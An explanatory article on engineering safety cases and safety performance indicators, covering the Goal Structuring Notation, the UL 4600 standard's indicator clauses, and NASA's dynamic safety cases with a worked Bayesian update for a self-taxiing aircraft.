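# Safety performance indicators and dynamic safety cases updated by field monitoring

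## What are a safety case and a safety performance indicator?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor examines it. Nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and some medical devices have safety cases. A safety performance indicator, or indicator for short, is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim in the argument so that data from real use can show the claim to be false. A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owner has linked to such data, with rules for revising it when the data change. Engineers developed these ideas mainly for aircraft and automated vehicles, and researchers have since applied them to the most capable general-purpose AI models.

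### The parts of a safety case

A nuclear reactor's trip system must shut the reactor down quickly when something goes wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) uses part of the safety argument for such a system as its worked example.

The top claim in that part is that the system responds in less than 5 seconds. Two lower claims support it. One is that an analysis of the program code put the worst-case response at 2.7 seconds, and the other is that the slowest response engineers measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. The evidence for the 2.7-second claim is the record of the timing analysis. That claim also depends on the assumption that the analysts used correct execution times for the computer's individual instructions. If those times are wrong, the 2.7-second figure is wrong too, even if the rest of the analysis is correct.

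In the complete safety case, the 5-second claim is one of many supports for the broader claim that the control system is acceptably safe. Such a broad claim means little until its terms are defined. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The case defines "routine use" by the instructions in the user's guide, and "adequately safe" as having the risk from every hazard reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Even with these terms defined, the argument is inductive, so the evidence can make the top claim probable but cannot prove it.

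Engineers usually draw such an argument as a tree, most often in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s and tested it with companies such as Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the university's own account, they combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with goal-based methods for writing software requirements. A claim is called a "goal" and drawn in a rectangle, and a piece of evidence is called a "solution". A "strategy" explains why a set of lower claims together support the higher one. One kind of arrow links a claim to whatever supports it, and another links it to the context or assumptions under which it holds.

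The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which also has symbols for recording challenges to an argument. Drawing the argument as a tree shows readers which claims depend on which others, something that is often hard to see in a long prose report, but it adds no evidence.

### Why safety cases were long written for approval

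Accidents drove the spread of safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry had them early. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a plant needs a licence before it operates, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the idea from there into other industries. An explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the Seveso disaster in Italy followed in 1976, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for every offshore installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

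Under this arrangement, the safety case mattered most when the system was accepted. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), describes the traditional case as static, meant to create enough confidence at design time to approve a system for service. On that view, the argument should rarely need to change, and a change after operation begins means the argument was invalid from the start.

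The nuclear licence condition requires safety cases to be maintained as well as produced, and British railway regulations of 1994 told operators to revise theirs whenever appropriate. Kelly and McDermid complain that such standards demanded revision but gave little advice on how to do it. Lord Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the operator that it had been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) cite his view in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six British industries, and warn that inexperienced organisations can end up writing safety cases mainly for compliance.

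The Nimrod is the standard example of where that can lead. In September 2006, leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave's earlier official review of the loss found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and Hawkins quotes its verdict that the case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

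### How a safety case becomes wrong after deployment

The Nimrod safety case was already bad when it was signed. Even a careful safety case can turn out to be wrong, because the first version is written before the system has run and consists largely of predictions, such as how often parts will fail and how operators will behave. For this reason, Kelly and McDermid consider later revision almost inevitable, even if the system and the regulations stay the same.

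Changes after design can further weaken a safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, give the example of an assumption that held at design time but fails in use because the environment has changed. In automated driving, the subject of their paper, the manufacturer also periodically updates the software in cars already on the road. Evidence from tests of the old version supports the new one only if somebody can show that the differences don't matter.

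An assumption can also be false from the start without anyone noticing. In Hawkins's example, the safety argument for an insulin pump covers every hazard in a log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. After the pumps are in use, some patients turn out to be allergic to the materials. The claims about the three logged hazards may still be true, but the overall argument depended on the log being complete.

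Changes in people's behaviour are the hardest to see. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that a driver who hears the buzzer will act on it. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers can learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The equipment works as before and engineers receive no fault report, but a safeguard has been lost. Safety researchers call this gradual relaxation practical drift.

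Once somebody has recognised a problem, they need to find out how far it reaches. Kelly and McDermid call the spread of one change through the rest of a safety case a "ripple effect", and they use the tree to trace it. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads to every claim that relies on it, then to the claims above those, and so on towards the top. A change of context also spreads downwards, because lower claims inherit the context of the claims above them. For example, if an aircraft's operating limits change, its engineers need to review every claim they made within the old limits.

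In the reactor example, engineers discover after the regulator has accepted the case that the timing analysis tool had a flaw. This casts doubt on the analysis results and the 2.7-second claim. It also weakens support for the 5-second claim above it, but has little effect beyond that, because a test using a different method gave 2.4 seconds, well below 5. The operator could accept a weaker argument for a while, but Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the lower claim and leave the upper one unchanged. They would also have to check that the assumption about instruction times still held for the new analysis.

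A case with only one line of support has no such protection. In another of their examples, operating experience contradicts a component's failure data. This undermines the claim about the component's reliability, then the estimate of how often the system fails, and finally the overall claim that the system is safe.

Tracing the arrows shows only which claims might be undermined. An engineer still has to decide which ones are, and Kelly and McDermid want the reasons recorded even when the decision is "no impact". Their procedure explains well how to respond to a challenge to the safety case, but it starts only once somebody has recognised the challenge, which they admit can be extremely difficult. They ask operators to collect data in service, but they do not require each claim to have a numerical threshold at which the data count against it.

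### The indicator, element by element

An indicator is meant to supply that number. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, now uses a definition from a blog post by two specialists in automated vehicle safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric, "supported by evidence", that is compared with a threshold to determine whether one of the safety case's claims still holds.

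The metric is a value that describes the product, its design, the process that produced it, or how well people follow procedures. Examples include incidents per million kilometres, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, and serious defects per thousand lines of code.

"Supported by evidence" means that the value is measured. A failure rate that engineers calculated from theory may belong in the safety case, but it can't serve as an indicator, because indicators are meant to reveal errors in the theory.

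The threshold determines whether the value passes or fails. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera with 1% false negatives, meaning that it misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether that is good enough depends on what the vehicle's other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives. Suppose a second sensor also misses 1% of objects. If the two fail independently, both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. If the same fog blinds both, they could both miss it close to 1 time in 100. So 1% might be acceptable in one vehicle but not in another, and an engineer can only set the threshold by looking at how much the rest of the argument depends on that camera.

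A safety performance indicator compares a metric with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. While the metric stays on the acceptable side of the threshold, the indicator supports the claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the indicator is in violation and, by Koopman and Kane's definition, the claim is false. The safety case therefore had a gap, and someone should find it and repair the argument.

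How much a violation matters depends on where the claim is in the tree. For example, an indicator on the reactor's trip system might track the slowest response in each month's tests, with a threshold of 2.7 seconds. A reading of 3.1 seconds would falsify the result of the code analysis but not the 5-second claim. Ratiu and colleagues expect violations of low-level claims to be more frequent and less severe, because margins and other safety mechanisms keep a local shortfall from becoming an accident. They also point out that although a violation counts against a claim, a claim can be false without its indicator being violated, since no metric covers every way in which a claim can fail. A large safety case also has far more claims than anyone can monitor.

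Denney and colleagues at NASA define the term a little differently. In their definitions, a measure is something directly observable, a metric is a value computed from measures, such as the number of short landings per 10,000 landings, and an indicator is a metric with a threshold and a duration. The duration is useful because a limit of one short landing per 10,000 is hard to apply without a set period for counting.

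### What an indicator is not

Companies track many numbers that are not safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a driverless car takes corners. Passengers care about this, and it might correlate with crashes, since sloppy control could cause both rough cornering and crashes. But unless the safety case contains a claim that depends on smooth cornering, and a threshold for it, the number is an ordinary performance metric. An organisation can apply this strict test to every "safety metric" on its dashboard by asking which claim would fail if the number got worse.

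An indicator also differs from an on-board safety monitor, which watches one vehicle and acts immediately, for instance by stopping the car. An indicator tests the safety case's argument, and often there is nothing the individual vehicle can do about a violation. For example, a safety case might allow one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, it may be the one allowed, or it may be part of a trend of too many. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the whole fleet's incident record with its exposure, here the total distance driven. Koopman and Kane note that some violations will show up only in retrospect.

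### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes, injuries and other incidents. They are the most direct test of whether a system is safe, and they can expose hazards that nobody listed, as the allergic reactions did for the pump. But people get hurt before the indicator changes. Lagging indicators also can't help someone decide whether to put the first vehicles on the road.

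A leading indicator should change before harm occurs. Ratiu and colleagues mention unexpected activations of a fail-safe, where the protection worked but should not have been needed. Koopman (2020), in *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)*, lists many more, including the share of time a car follows too closely to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the rate at which testing turns up surprises. Some metrics are both leading and lagging. Minor crashes, for example, are harm that has already happened, but they can also predict severe crashes if the ratio between the two is known.

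That proviso is the weak point of leading indicators. Koopman observes that the ratio is known for human drivers but may differ for self-driving cars. A self-driving car could have very few minor scrapes and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while traveling at full speed. So he asks for an argument that links each leading metric to the outcome it should predict, and warns against measuring things just because they are easy to measure.

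The link can be tested afterwards against experience. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitors on the indicators themselves. One checks for system-level losses that occur while every indicator on the lower-level claims stays within its threshold, since these are losses that the indicators should have predicted but did not.

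## What does UL 4600 require of safety performance indicators?

UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard for self-driving vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards body, developed it with the company Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Koopman, a principal contributor to the text, wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that users could expect an update every year or two, but the 2023 edition was still the latest on sale in June 2026.

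### A standard for judging safety cases

To conform to UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case for assessors to judge, rather than putting a vehicle through a fixed set of tests. The standard requires some specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but no particular design process, according to the scope statement of its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

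Each numbered clause states a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address, graded from "recommended" up to "mandatory". One clause covers the claim that the vehicle's perception works acceptably. The developer must support that claim with at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that aren't there), according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the draft that the standard's committee voted on.

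The standard sets no maximum for either rate. UL states on its own page that UL 4600 contains no performance criteria, no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises the standard's definition of "safe" as risk after mitigation that is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer therefore has to define "safe" and then argue that the vehicle meets that definition.

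Assessment does little to restrict this freedom. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the independent assessor can work for the developer, which does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company. A conformance report can therefore show outsiders how far the developer has met the standard's requirements without revealing any thresholds. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the current edition of the standard, describes those requirements in its scope statement as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case.

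### The clauses on indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case against data from the road, whereas older car safety standards concentrate on the period before sale. Koopman and Widen describe how, under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in road vehicles, the industry in practice presumes that a vehicle is safe once series production begins and attributes any later safety defect to a mistake in development or manufacturing. Ratiu and colleagues list the relevant clauses of the 2023 edition of UL 4600, which are scattered through the standard, with the main group in chapter 16.

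Clause 16.1.1 requires developers to include indicators in the safety case, so a dashboard kept separate from the argument would not be enough. Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how to define them. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes what they might measure. Some indicators, such as collisions, near misses and traffic violations, reflect the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Others test whether faults are as rare as the designers assumed. For example, if the design allows for the loss of one network packet in a million, losing one in ten on the road would indicate a problem. Koopman also wants developers to count surprises, such as an object whose classification flickers between two types, and to record how often fail-safes activate and how often they work when they do.

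Many such faults do no visible harm at first, because a backup masks them. In one of Koopman's examples, a car has two redundant computers. The designers assumed that each would fail once a year, but one is failing every 10 minutes, and a passenger could ride all day without noticing. If a failed computer takes one second to restart and failures are independent, both computers would be down together about once in 16 million years of driving as designed, but once in 300 years with the faulty computer. In a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles in constant use, that is about three times a year. An indicator that tracked each computer's failure rate would reveal the problem on the first day.

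Under note 16.2.2.6.2, lagging indicators alone are not acceptable, so the developer also needs leading indicators. A company that counted only collisions would learn about each fault only from an accident. Prompt 6.5.1.3, in the chapter on risk assessment, covers comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the lagging results and recalibrating them. Although a leading indicator that nobody has compared with outcomes may predict nothing, this prompt is only "highly recommended".

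For aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce, prompt 5.4.3.2 requires indicators to help keep the evidence valid. Evidence about behaviour in rare weather, for instance, is hard to renew by repeating a test.

Once vehicles are in use, clause 16.3.1 covers collecting violations and the underlying metric data, and clause 16.3.2 covers using them to improve the "item", meaning the vehicle together with the infrastructure and support services its safety depends on. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation for Edge Case Research, describe engineers tracing an alert to its root cause, which may lie in testing, operations, procedures or training data, and then revising the vehicle's design, the safety case and the risk evaluation. Clause 16.3.3 covers data that no indicator uses. For example, smooth cornering is normally just a performance metric, but if fleet records showed that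 it deteriorated before crashes, engineers could use it to improve their leading indicators.

A note in chapter 9 (9.1.4.6.3) requires the developer's configuration management to link indicator data to the configuration item they describe, such as one version of the perception software. Suppose half of a fleet runs an old version that misses 0.5% of objects and the other half runs a new version that misses 2%. The pooled rate is 1.25%, which would be below a threshold of 1.5% even though the new version exceeds it.

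Updates can also make an indicator out of date. Prompt 14.6.2.2 requires the developer to consider updating the indicators when analysing how an update affects safety. For example, an update that lets a car drive faster in rain leaves less time to recover from a missed object, so the old threshold for misses may be too lenient.

### Where the threshold values come from

None of these clauses sets a threshold. For a low-level indicator, the threshold usually comes from the safety analysis. If the engineers assumed in that analysis that a fail-safe works 99% of the time, 99% is the natural threshold. A fail-safe that works only 90% of the time lets through ten times as many failures as they assumed.

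But whether 99% is good enough depends on how often the vehicle needs the fail-safe, how bad the consequences are when it doesn't work, and how much total risk the developer accepts. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards rather than judging each one separately. A developer who loosens one threshold must then reduce risk elsewhere or accept a higher total. Because the standard sets no limit on that total, two developers could attach the same metric to the same claim with thresholds ten times apart and both conform, if each argued consistently from its own definition of acceptable risk.

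Letting developers set their own thresholds is reasonable for a standard that covers both delivery robots and heavy trucks, since a threshold that suits one would be wrong for the other. As a result, conformance to UL 4600 shows little about how strict a developer's thresholds are.

### The argument for relying on indicators

Even with good thresholds, someone has to explain why a set of indicators should keep a safety case valid. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom worked at Volkswagen companies, found that the standard and the literature around it often leave that reasoning implicit. They wrote it out as a separate safety argument in the same tree form. The top claim is that the company has built the indicators into its safety management system (its formal procedures for controlling safety risk) and uses them to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This requires the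 company to define the right indicators, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond adequately.

The indicators must include enough lagging indicators to record every vehicle-level incident, loss and near miss, and enough leading indicators to predict losses while the company still has time to react. They must also cover all the important parts of the safety case, and engineers must update them as the vehicle, its surroundings and the safety case change.

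Vehicles have to detect, store and transmit violations reliably. Ratiu and colleagues consider this collection step comparatively certain and mostly don't challenge it. Analyzing the violations is harder. Engineers need to update the risk they attach to a claim when its lagging indicator is violated, and work out what losses could follow when a leading indicator is violated. They also need to find each violation's root cause, because replacing a worn sensor won't help if the real problem is a false assumption about traffic.

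How quickly they must do this depends on how far the fleet drives. Suppose vehicles violate a certain indicator once per million kilometres on average. If each vehicle drives 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 100 produces a violation about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 produces one about every 5 days. If an investigation takes two weeks, they can usually finish it before the next violation in the small fleet, but not in the large one.

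### Why the absence of violations proves little

A violation falsifies the claim, but the claim can be false even without one, because the indicator misses some of the ways this can happen. Ratiu and colleagues therefore call an indicator an "under-specified estimate" of the claim's negation.

For example, a safety case might include the claim that a car gives way to people on pedestrian crossings. A developer could count the times the car drives onto a crossing while its sensors register a pedestrian there. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is false. But the count omits pedestrians the sensors never detected, so a car with poor sensors could fail to give way and still have a count of zero.

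In the qualitative argument of Ratiu and colleagues, a violation refutes the claim, but a period without violations does not increase confidence in it numerically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) does count such a period in the claim's favour. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief rises gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold and is cut immediately after a violation.

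Herd and colleagues tried this on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests, the software had missed 106 of 2,440 cones, or about 4%. Their indicator is evaluated over ten video frames at a time, and a frame is a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. For a window with *r* good frames and *s* violations, belief that the indicator holds is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2). Ten good frames give a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, and the remaining 0.17 is uncertainty. The method then combines this result with the existing confidence in the claim.

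Under this indicator, a frame in which the software misses 40% of the cones counts as good, though that is about nine times the miss rate in the tests. A frame with no cones in range also counts as good, so a drive along an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. A clean record is useful evidence only if it comes from situations in which the indicator could have been violated. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although they may show the same cones in the same light. Herd and colleagues want to relax that assumption in later work, and they warn that thresholds may need extensive tuning and validation in real use.

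### Objections, and indicators that monitor the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues raise eleven objections to their own argument. The broadest is that roads are so varied and the vehicles so complex that no set of indicators can detect enough of the ways a safety case might fail. Indicators on the right claims may still miss too many cases in which those claims are false, and a large safety case will have branches with no indicators. No one can guarantee that the leading indicators will predict losses. Even if they do, the warning may come too late for engineers to find the cause and act on it.

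Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-indicators" that monitor the indicators for signs that one of these objections is proving correct, without claiming to refute them. To check coverage and prediction, the meta-indicators compare different levels of the safety case. The developer needs to add lower-level indicators if a loss occurs with no violation lower down, or if there is a violation on a high-level claim while every indicator on the lower-level claims stays within its threshold.

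Another meta-indicator detects new violations of an indicator that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the earlier ones. The fleet of 1,000 vehicles described above would trigger it within days. Ratiu and colleagues would then want immediate contingency measures, because the safety team can no longer keep up. This only indirectly answers the objection about warning time, because a team with no backlog could still receive its first warning an hour before a crash. Other meta-indicators track violations for which nobody can find a cause, and responses that fail to prevent further violations.

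This is a good reply to the concern about weak prediction, because engineers can measure how often a leading indicator works even though nobody can prove beforehand that it will. It is less convincing for incomplete coverage. Engineers may discover a gap only when somebody gets hurt, so the check for unpredicted losses is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. Comparing a vehicle-level count of near misses with the lower-level indicators could reveal a gap earlier, if the vehicle or somebody nearby detects the near misses.

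### A loss that no lower-level indicator predicted

Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* describes a car that uses a majority vote among three types of sensor to decide whether an object is there. The following numbers are invented. The safety case claims that each sensor misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, two or more will miss the same pedestrian about 3 times in a million, and the safety case claims that rate for the whole vehicle.

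The car cannot directly count the pedestrians it has missed. Koopman proposes counting how often one of three sensors disagrees with the other two, and treating that sensor as wrong. But if 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is crouching beside a parked car and none of the sensors recognises a person in that position, the car will miss those pedestrians and the count will not include them.

| Misses per million pedestrians | Highest number claimed | Number recorded by voting | True number |
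|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor | 1,000 | about 800 | about 900 |
| Whole vehicle | 3 | none | about 102 |

Each sensor misses about 800 pedestrians for reasons specific to that sensor, and all three miss the same 100 crouching people. The voting records omit those 100 because they only capture disagreements between sensors. Even a complete count would give only 900 misses per sensor, which is within the threshold. But the vehicle as a whole misses about 34 times as many pedestrians as the safety case claims.

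Then one of the cars hits a crouching person. The indicators for the sensors, computers, network and fail-safes are all normal. The collision indicator may also be within its threshold, if the safety case allows for a few collisions over the distance the fleet has driven. Only the meta-indicator for unpredicted losses responds. Engineers have to investigate whether an indicator is missing, because the collision could be one of the few that the safety case allows for.

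If they do, they will find that the claims about the individual sensors are true. The false claim, that the sensors fail independently, had no indicator. They could add one by having people label a sample of recorded video and counting the pedestrians that at least two sensors missed. In a sample of 100,000 pedestrians, they should find about 10, while the safety case predicts 0.3. The developer could have run the same check before the collision, but only if somebody had thought to question independence.

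Ratiu and colleagues have not tested their argument or meta-indicators on a real fleet. They describe the paper as initial work, report no vehicle data and leave validation of the meta-indicators for the future. Herd and colleagues tested their method only in a driving simulator. The software there can count every missed cone because it has an exact list of the cones in each scene, which a car on a real road does not have.

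## How does a dynamic safety case turn field data into a revised risk estimate?

A violated indicator shows that a claim is false, but not how much more likely an accident has become. To estimate that, engineers need a model of how accidents happen, with a probability for each step, and a way to revise those probabilities as operating records come in. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have worked towards this since 2015. Their fullest example, an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, uses illustrative numbers rather than flight records.

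### The 2015 proposal

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed the dynamic safety case as a way to manage safety proactively for as long as a system is in use. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* later summarised the proposal as re-evaluating design-time assumptions while the system runs. Monitoring would then find the problems that Kelly and McDermid's procedure relies on people to notice.

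The proposed lifecycle has four stages. Engineers identify where the safety case is uncertain, monitor the system in operation, analyse the data to update their confidence in the affected claims, and respond. For the warning buzzer in British train cabs, an uncertain assumption would be that drivers act on it. Engineers would record how often drivers cancel the buzzer without braking, revise their confidence in the assumption, and change either the buzzer or the safety argument.

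A rule connects the monitoring to the argument by pairing a condition with an action. For the buzzer, an invented rule might be: if drivers cancel more than 1 warning in 1,000 without braking, mark the assumption as unsupported, mark every claim that relies on it for review, and assign an engineer to investigate. Software can do the marking, but an engineer has to judge the remaining evidence. Denney and Pai (2024) still expect this division of work in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*.

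Rules like this only work if software can search the safety case. In a prose report, a program can't reliably find every claim that depends on drivers obeying a buzzer. Herd and colleagues list greater formality among the principles of the 2015 proposal.

### Colouring the argument

NASA's software for building safety cases, AdvoCATE, has an early version of such rules. In the 2023 presentation by Denney and colleagues, engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence in the argument tree, and the tool checks the condition against live data. One condition is that a monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Another is that a machine-learning component's inputs, such as camera images, resemble its training data. If they don't, test results from the training conditions are weak evidence of how the component will behave now.

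The tool colours the evidence green for very high confidence, orange for uncertain, and red for very low confidence or none. It then colours each claim according to the claims below it. The presentation has a strict and a permissive rule for red:

| Colours of the supporting claims | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| All green | Green | Green |
| Some orange, none red | Orange | Orange |
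| Some red, none green | Red | Red |
| Some red, some green | Red | Not defined |

The published rules don't cover the case in the last cell. A claim with one red and two green supports doesn't meet the conditions for green or orange, and it doesn't meet the permissive condition for red because it still has green supports. The NASA team presumably intended orange.

In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, the flaw in the timing tool would turn the 2.7-second claim red, while the 2.4-second claim from tests stayed green. The strict rule would also turn the 5-second claim red, although the slowest measured response was less than half the limit. The strict rule suits a claim that needs all of its supports, such as the claim that a vehicle has mitigated every hazard in a list. It is too strict where two lines of evidence each support the same claim.

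It also makes the top claim in a large tree very sensitive. Suppose a safety case has 100 monitored conditions, each false 1% of the time and independent of the others. At least one will be false 63% of the time. If every claim along the way follows the strict rule, the top claim will be red just as often.

Even with better rules, three colours can't show how far the risk has moved. The presentation mentions finer alternatives, including a continuous range of colours and subjective logic (a calculus of belief, disbelief and uncertainty), which Herd and colleagues later used. But confidence in a claim is not the probability of an accident. Denney and Pai object that earlier work on monitoring safety cases, including their own, can suggest which part of an argument has failed but leaves the change in risk implicit.

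### An aircraft that taxis itself

Their 2024 paper therefore connects the indicators to a second model, a bow-tie diagram, which shows how an accident could develop. Causes are on the left, the hazard is in the middle, and the harmful outcomes are on the right. Safeguards called barriers sit between them to stop one event from leading to the next. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works in the stated conditions.

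The aircraft in the example follows the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The hazard is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than the design allows. If nothing corrects this, the aircraft may run off the side of the runway. The example covers only taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind.

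The diagram includes two causes of the hazard. The controller can malfunction and steer the aircraft away from the centreline, or the centreline markings can be obscured. Four barriers should keep either cause from leading to the hazard: runtime monitoring, a switch to a backup controller, redundancy, and "perception failover", which disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. If the hazard still occurs, a fifth barrier, emergency braking, should stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway.

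Denney and Pai give each cause a probability of 0.05 and use the barriers' integrities to calculate an overrun probability of about 1.6 in 100,000 taxi operations. On their risk matrix, which combines probability with severity, this is category 4D, a low risk, and they take it as the approved baseline.

At that rate, an operator would expect one overrun in about 62,500 taxi operations under these conditions. If the rate rose by 50%, the operator would expect one in about 42,000, but could not detect the change by counting overruns until several had happened. Counting barrier failures provides evidence much sooner, because barriers can fail even when the aircraft stays on the runway.

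### Setting the indicator for one barrier

In the example, engineers test the perception failover 32 times before deployment. It works 24 times and fails 8 times, so the best single estimate of its integrity is 24/32, or 0.75.

Thirty-two tests leave some doubt about the true integrity. Denney and Pai describe this doubt with a beta distribution, which assigns a weight to every possible integrity between 0 and 1. Their prior, the estimate before any operational data, is Beta(24, 8), where 24 and 8 are the numbers of successes and failures in testing. Its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is about 0.075.

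They set the indicator's threshold from the same distribution. They want field results that would show the barrier to be at least as good as the tests suggested, so they add one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.825. They conclude that at least 8 successes in 10 operations would validate the barrier. The rounding is slightly generous, since 8 out of 10 is 0.80 and it would take 9 successes to reach 0.825.

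After deployment, the operator relaxes the barrier to use the runway more efficiently, so the neural network stays in control for longer after the aircraft starts to drift from its expected position. Denney and Pai insist that the operator continue to count failures against the original requirement, since failures caused by the relaxation would otherwise go uncounted.

In the next 10 operations, the operator counts 4 failures. The indicator allows 2, so it is in violation.

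### Updating the barrier's integrity

Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the new data. If *p* is the barrier's integrity, the prior gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*²³(1 − *p*)⁷. The probability of 6 successes and 4 failures is proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴. Multiplying the two gives *p*²⁹(1 − *p*)¹¹, which is proportional to the density of a Beta(30, 12) distribution.

The update adds the new successes to the old successes and the new failures to the old failures. The revised integrity, or posterior mean, is 30/42, or 0.714. Although the barrier failed in 40% of the operations, its estimated failure rate rises only from 25% to 28.6%, because the 32 tests outweigh the 10 operations.

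The 2023 presentation used a simpler rule, which updated the estimate only if the next batch had more failures than past results predicted, with the prediction rounded to a whole number. With 8 failures in 32 tests, the prediction for 10 operations is 2.5. Four failures would trigger an update to 12/42, the same failure rate that the Bayesian calculation gives. One failure would leave the estimate at 8/32, or 25%, whereas the Bayesian estimate would fall to 9/42, or 21.4%. The earlier rule is therefore cautious, but good results can never lower its estimate of risk.

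### From the barrier to the risk of an overrun

Denney and Pai also update the probability that the markings are obscured. Their prior is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 0.05. They reason that the markings must have been obscured at least 4 times for the perception failover to have failed 4 times. Adding 4 occurrences in 10 operations gives Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

With both new values in the model, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.5998 to 2.386 in 100,000. The risk stays in category 4D, and they say this suggests the relaxed barrier may be acceptably safe.

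But each category covers a range of probabilities, so risk can grow considerably without changing category. Denney and Pai therefore calculate a risk ratio, the current probability of the outcome divided by its approved baseline. Here it is 2.386/1.5998, or about 1.49, so the estimated risk of an overrun has risen by about half. They suggest calculating the ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line to the results. A positive slope would show that risk is growing even while each reading seems tolerable.

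After the 10 operations in the example, the indicator is in violation and the risk ratio is up by 49%, but the risk category is unchanged. The 2023 presentation adds a table of responses, from accepting the risk to ceasing operation, but the choice among them depends on whether the numbers are right.

### How much do 10 operations show?

The indicator would often be in violation even if the barrier were exactly as good as its tests suggested. With an integrity of 0.75, the probability of 3 or more failures in 10 independent operations is 47%, and the probability of 4 or more is 22%.

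This follows from Denney and Pai's threshold, which requires a result better than the baseline. That makes it hard for a mediocre barrier to pass, but a barrier at the baseline then fails nearly half the time. A violation here is therefore a reason to collect more data and investigate the failures, but it can't by itself establish that the barrier has deteriorated. Passing isn't strong evidence of a sound barrier either, because one whose integrity had dropped to 0.60 would still pass about 17% of the time.

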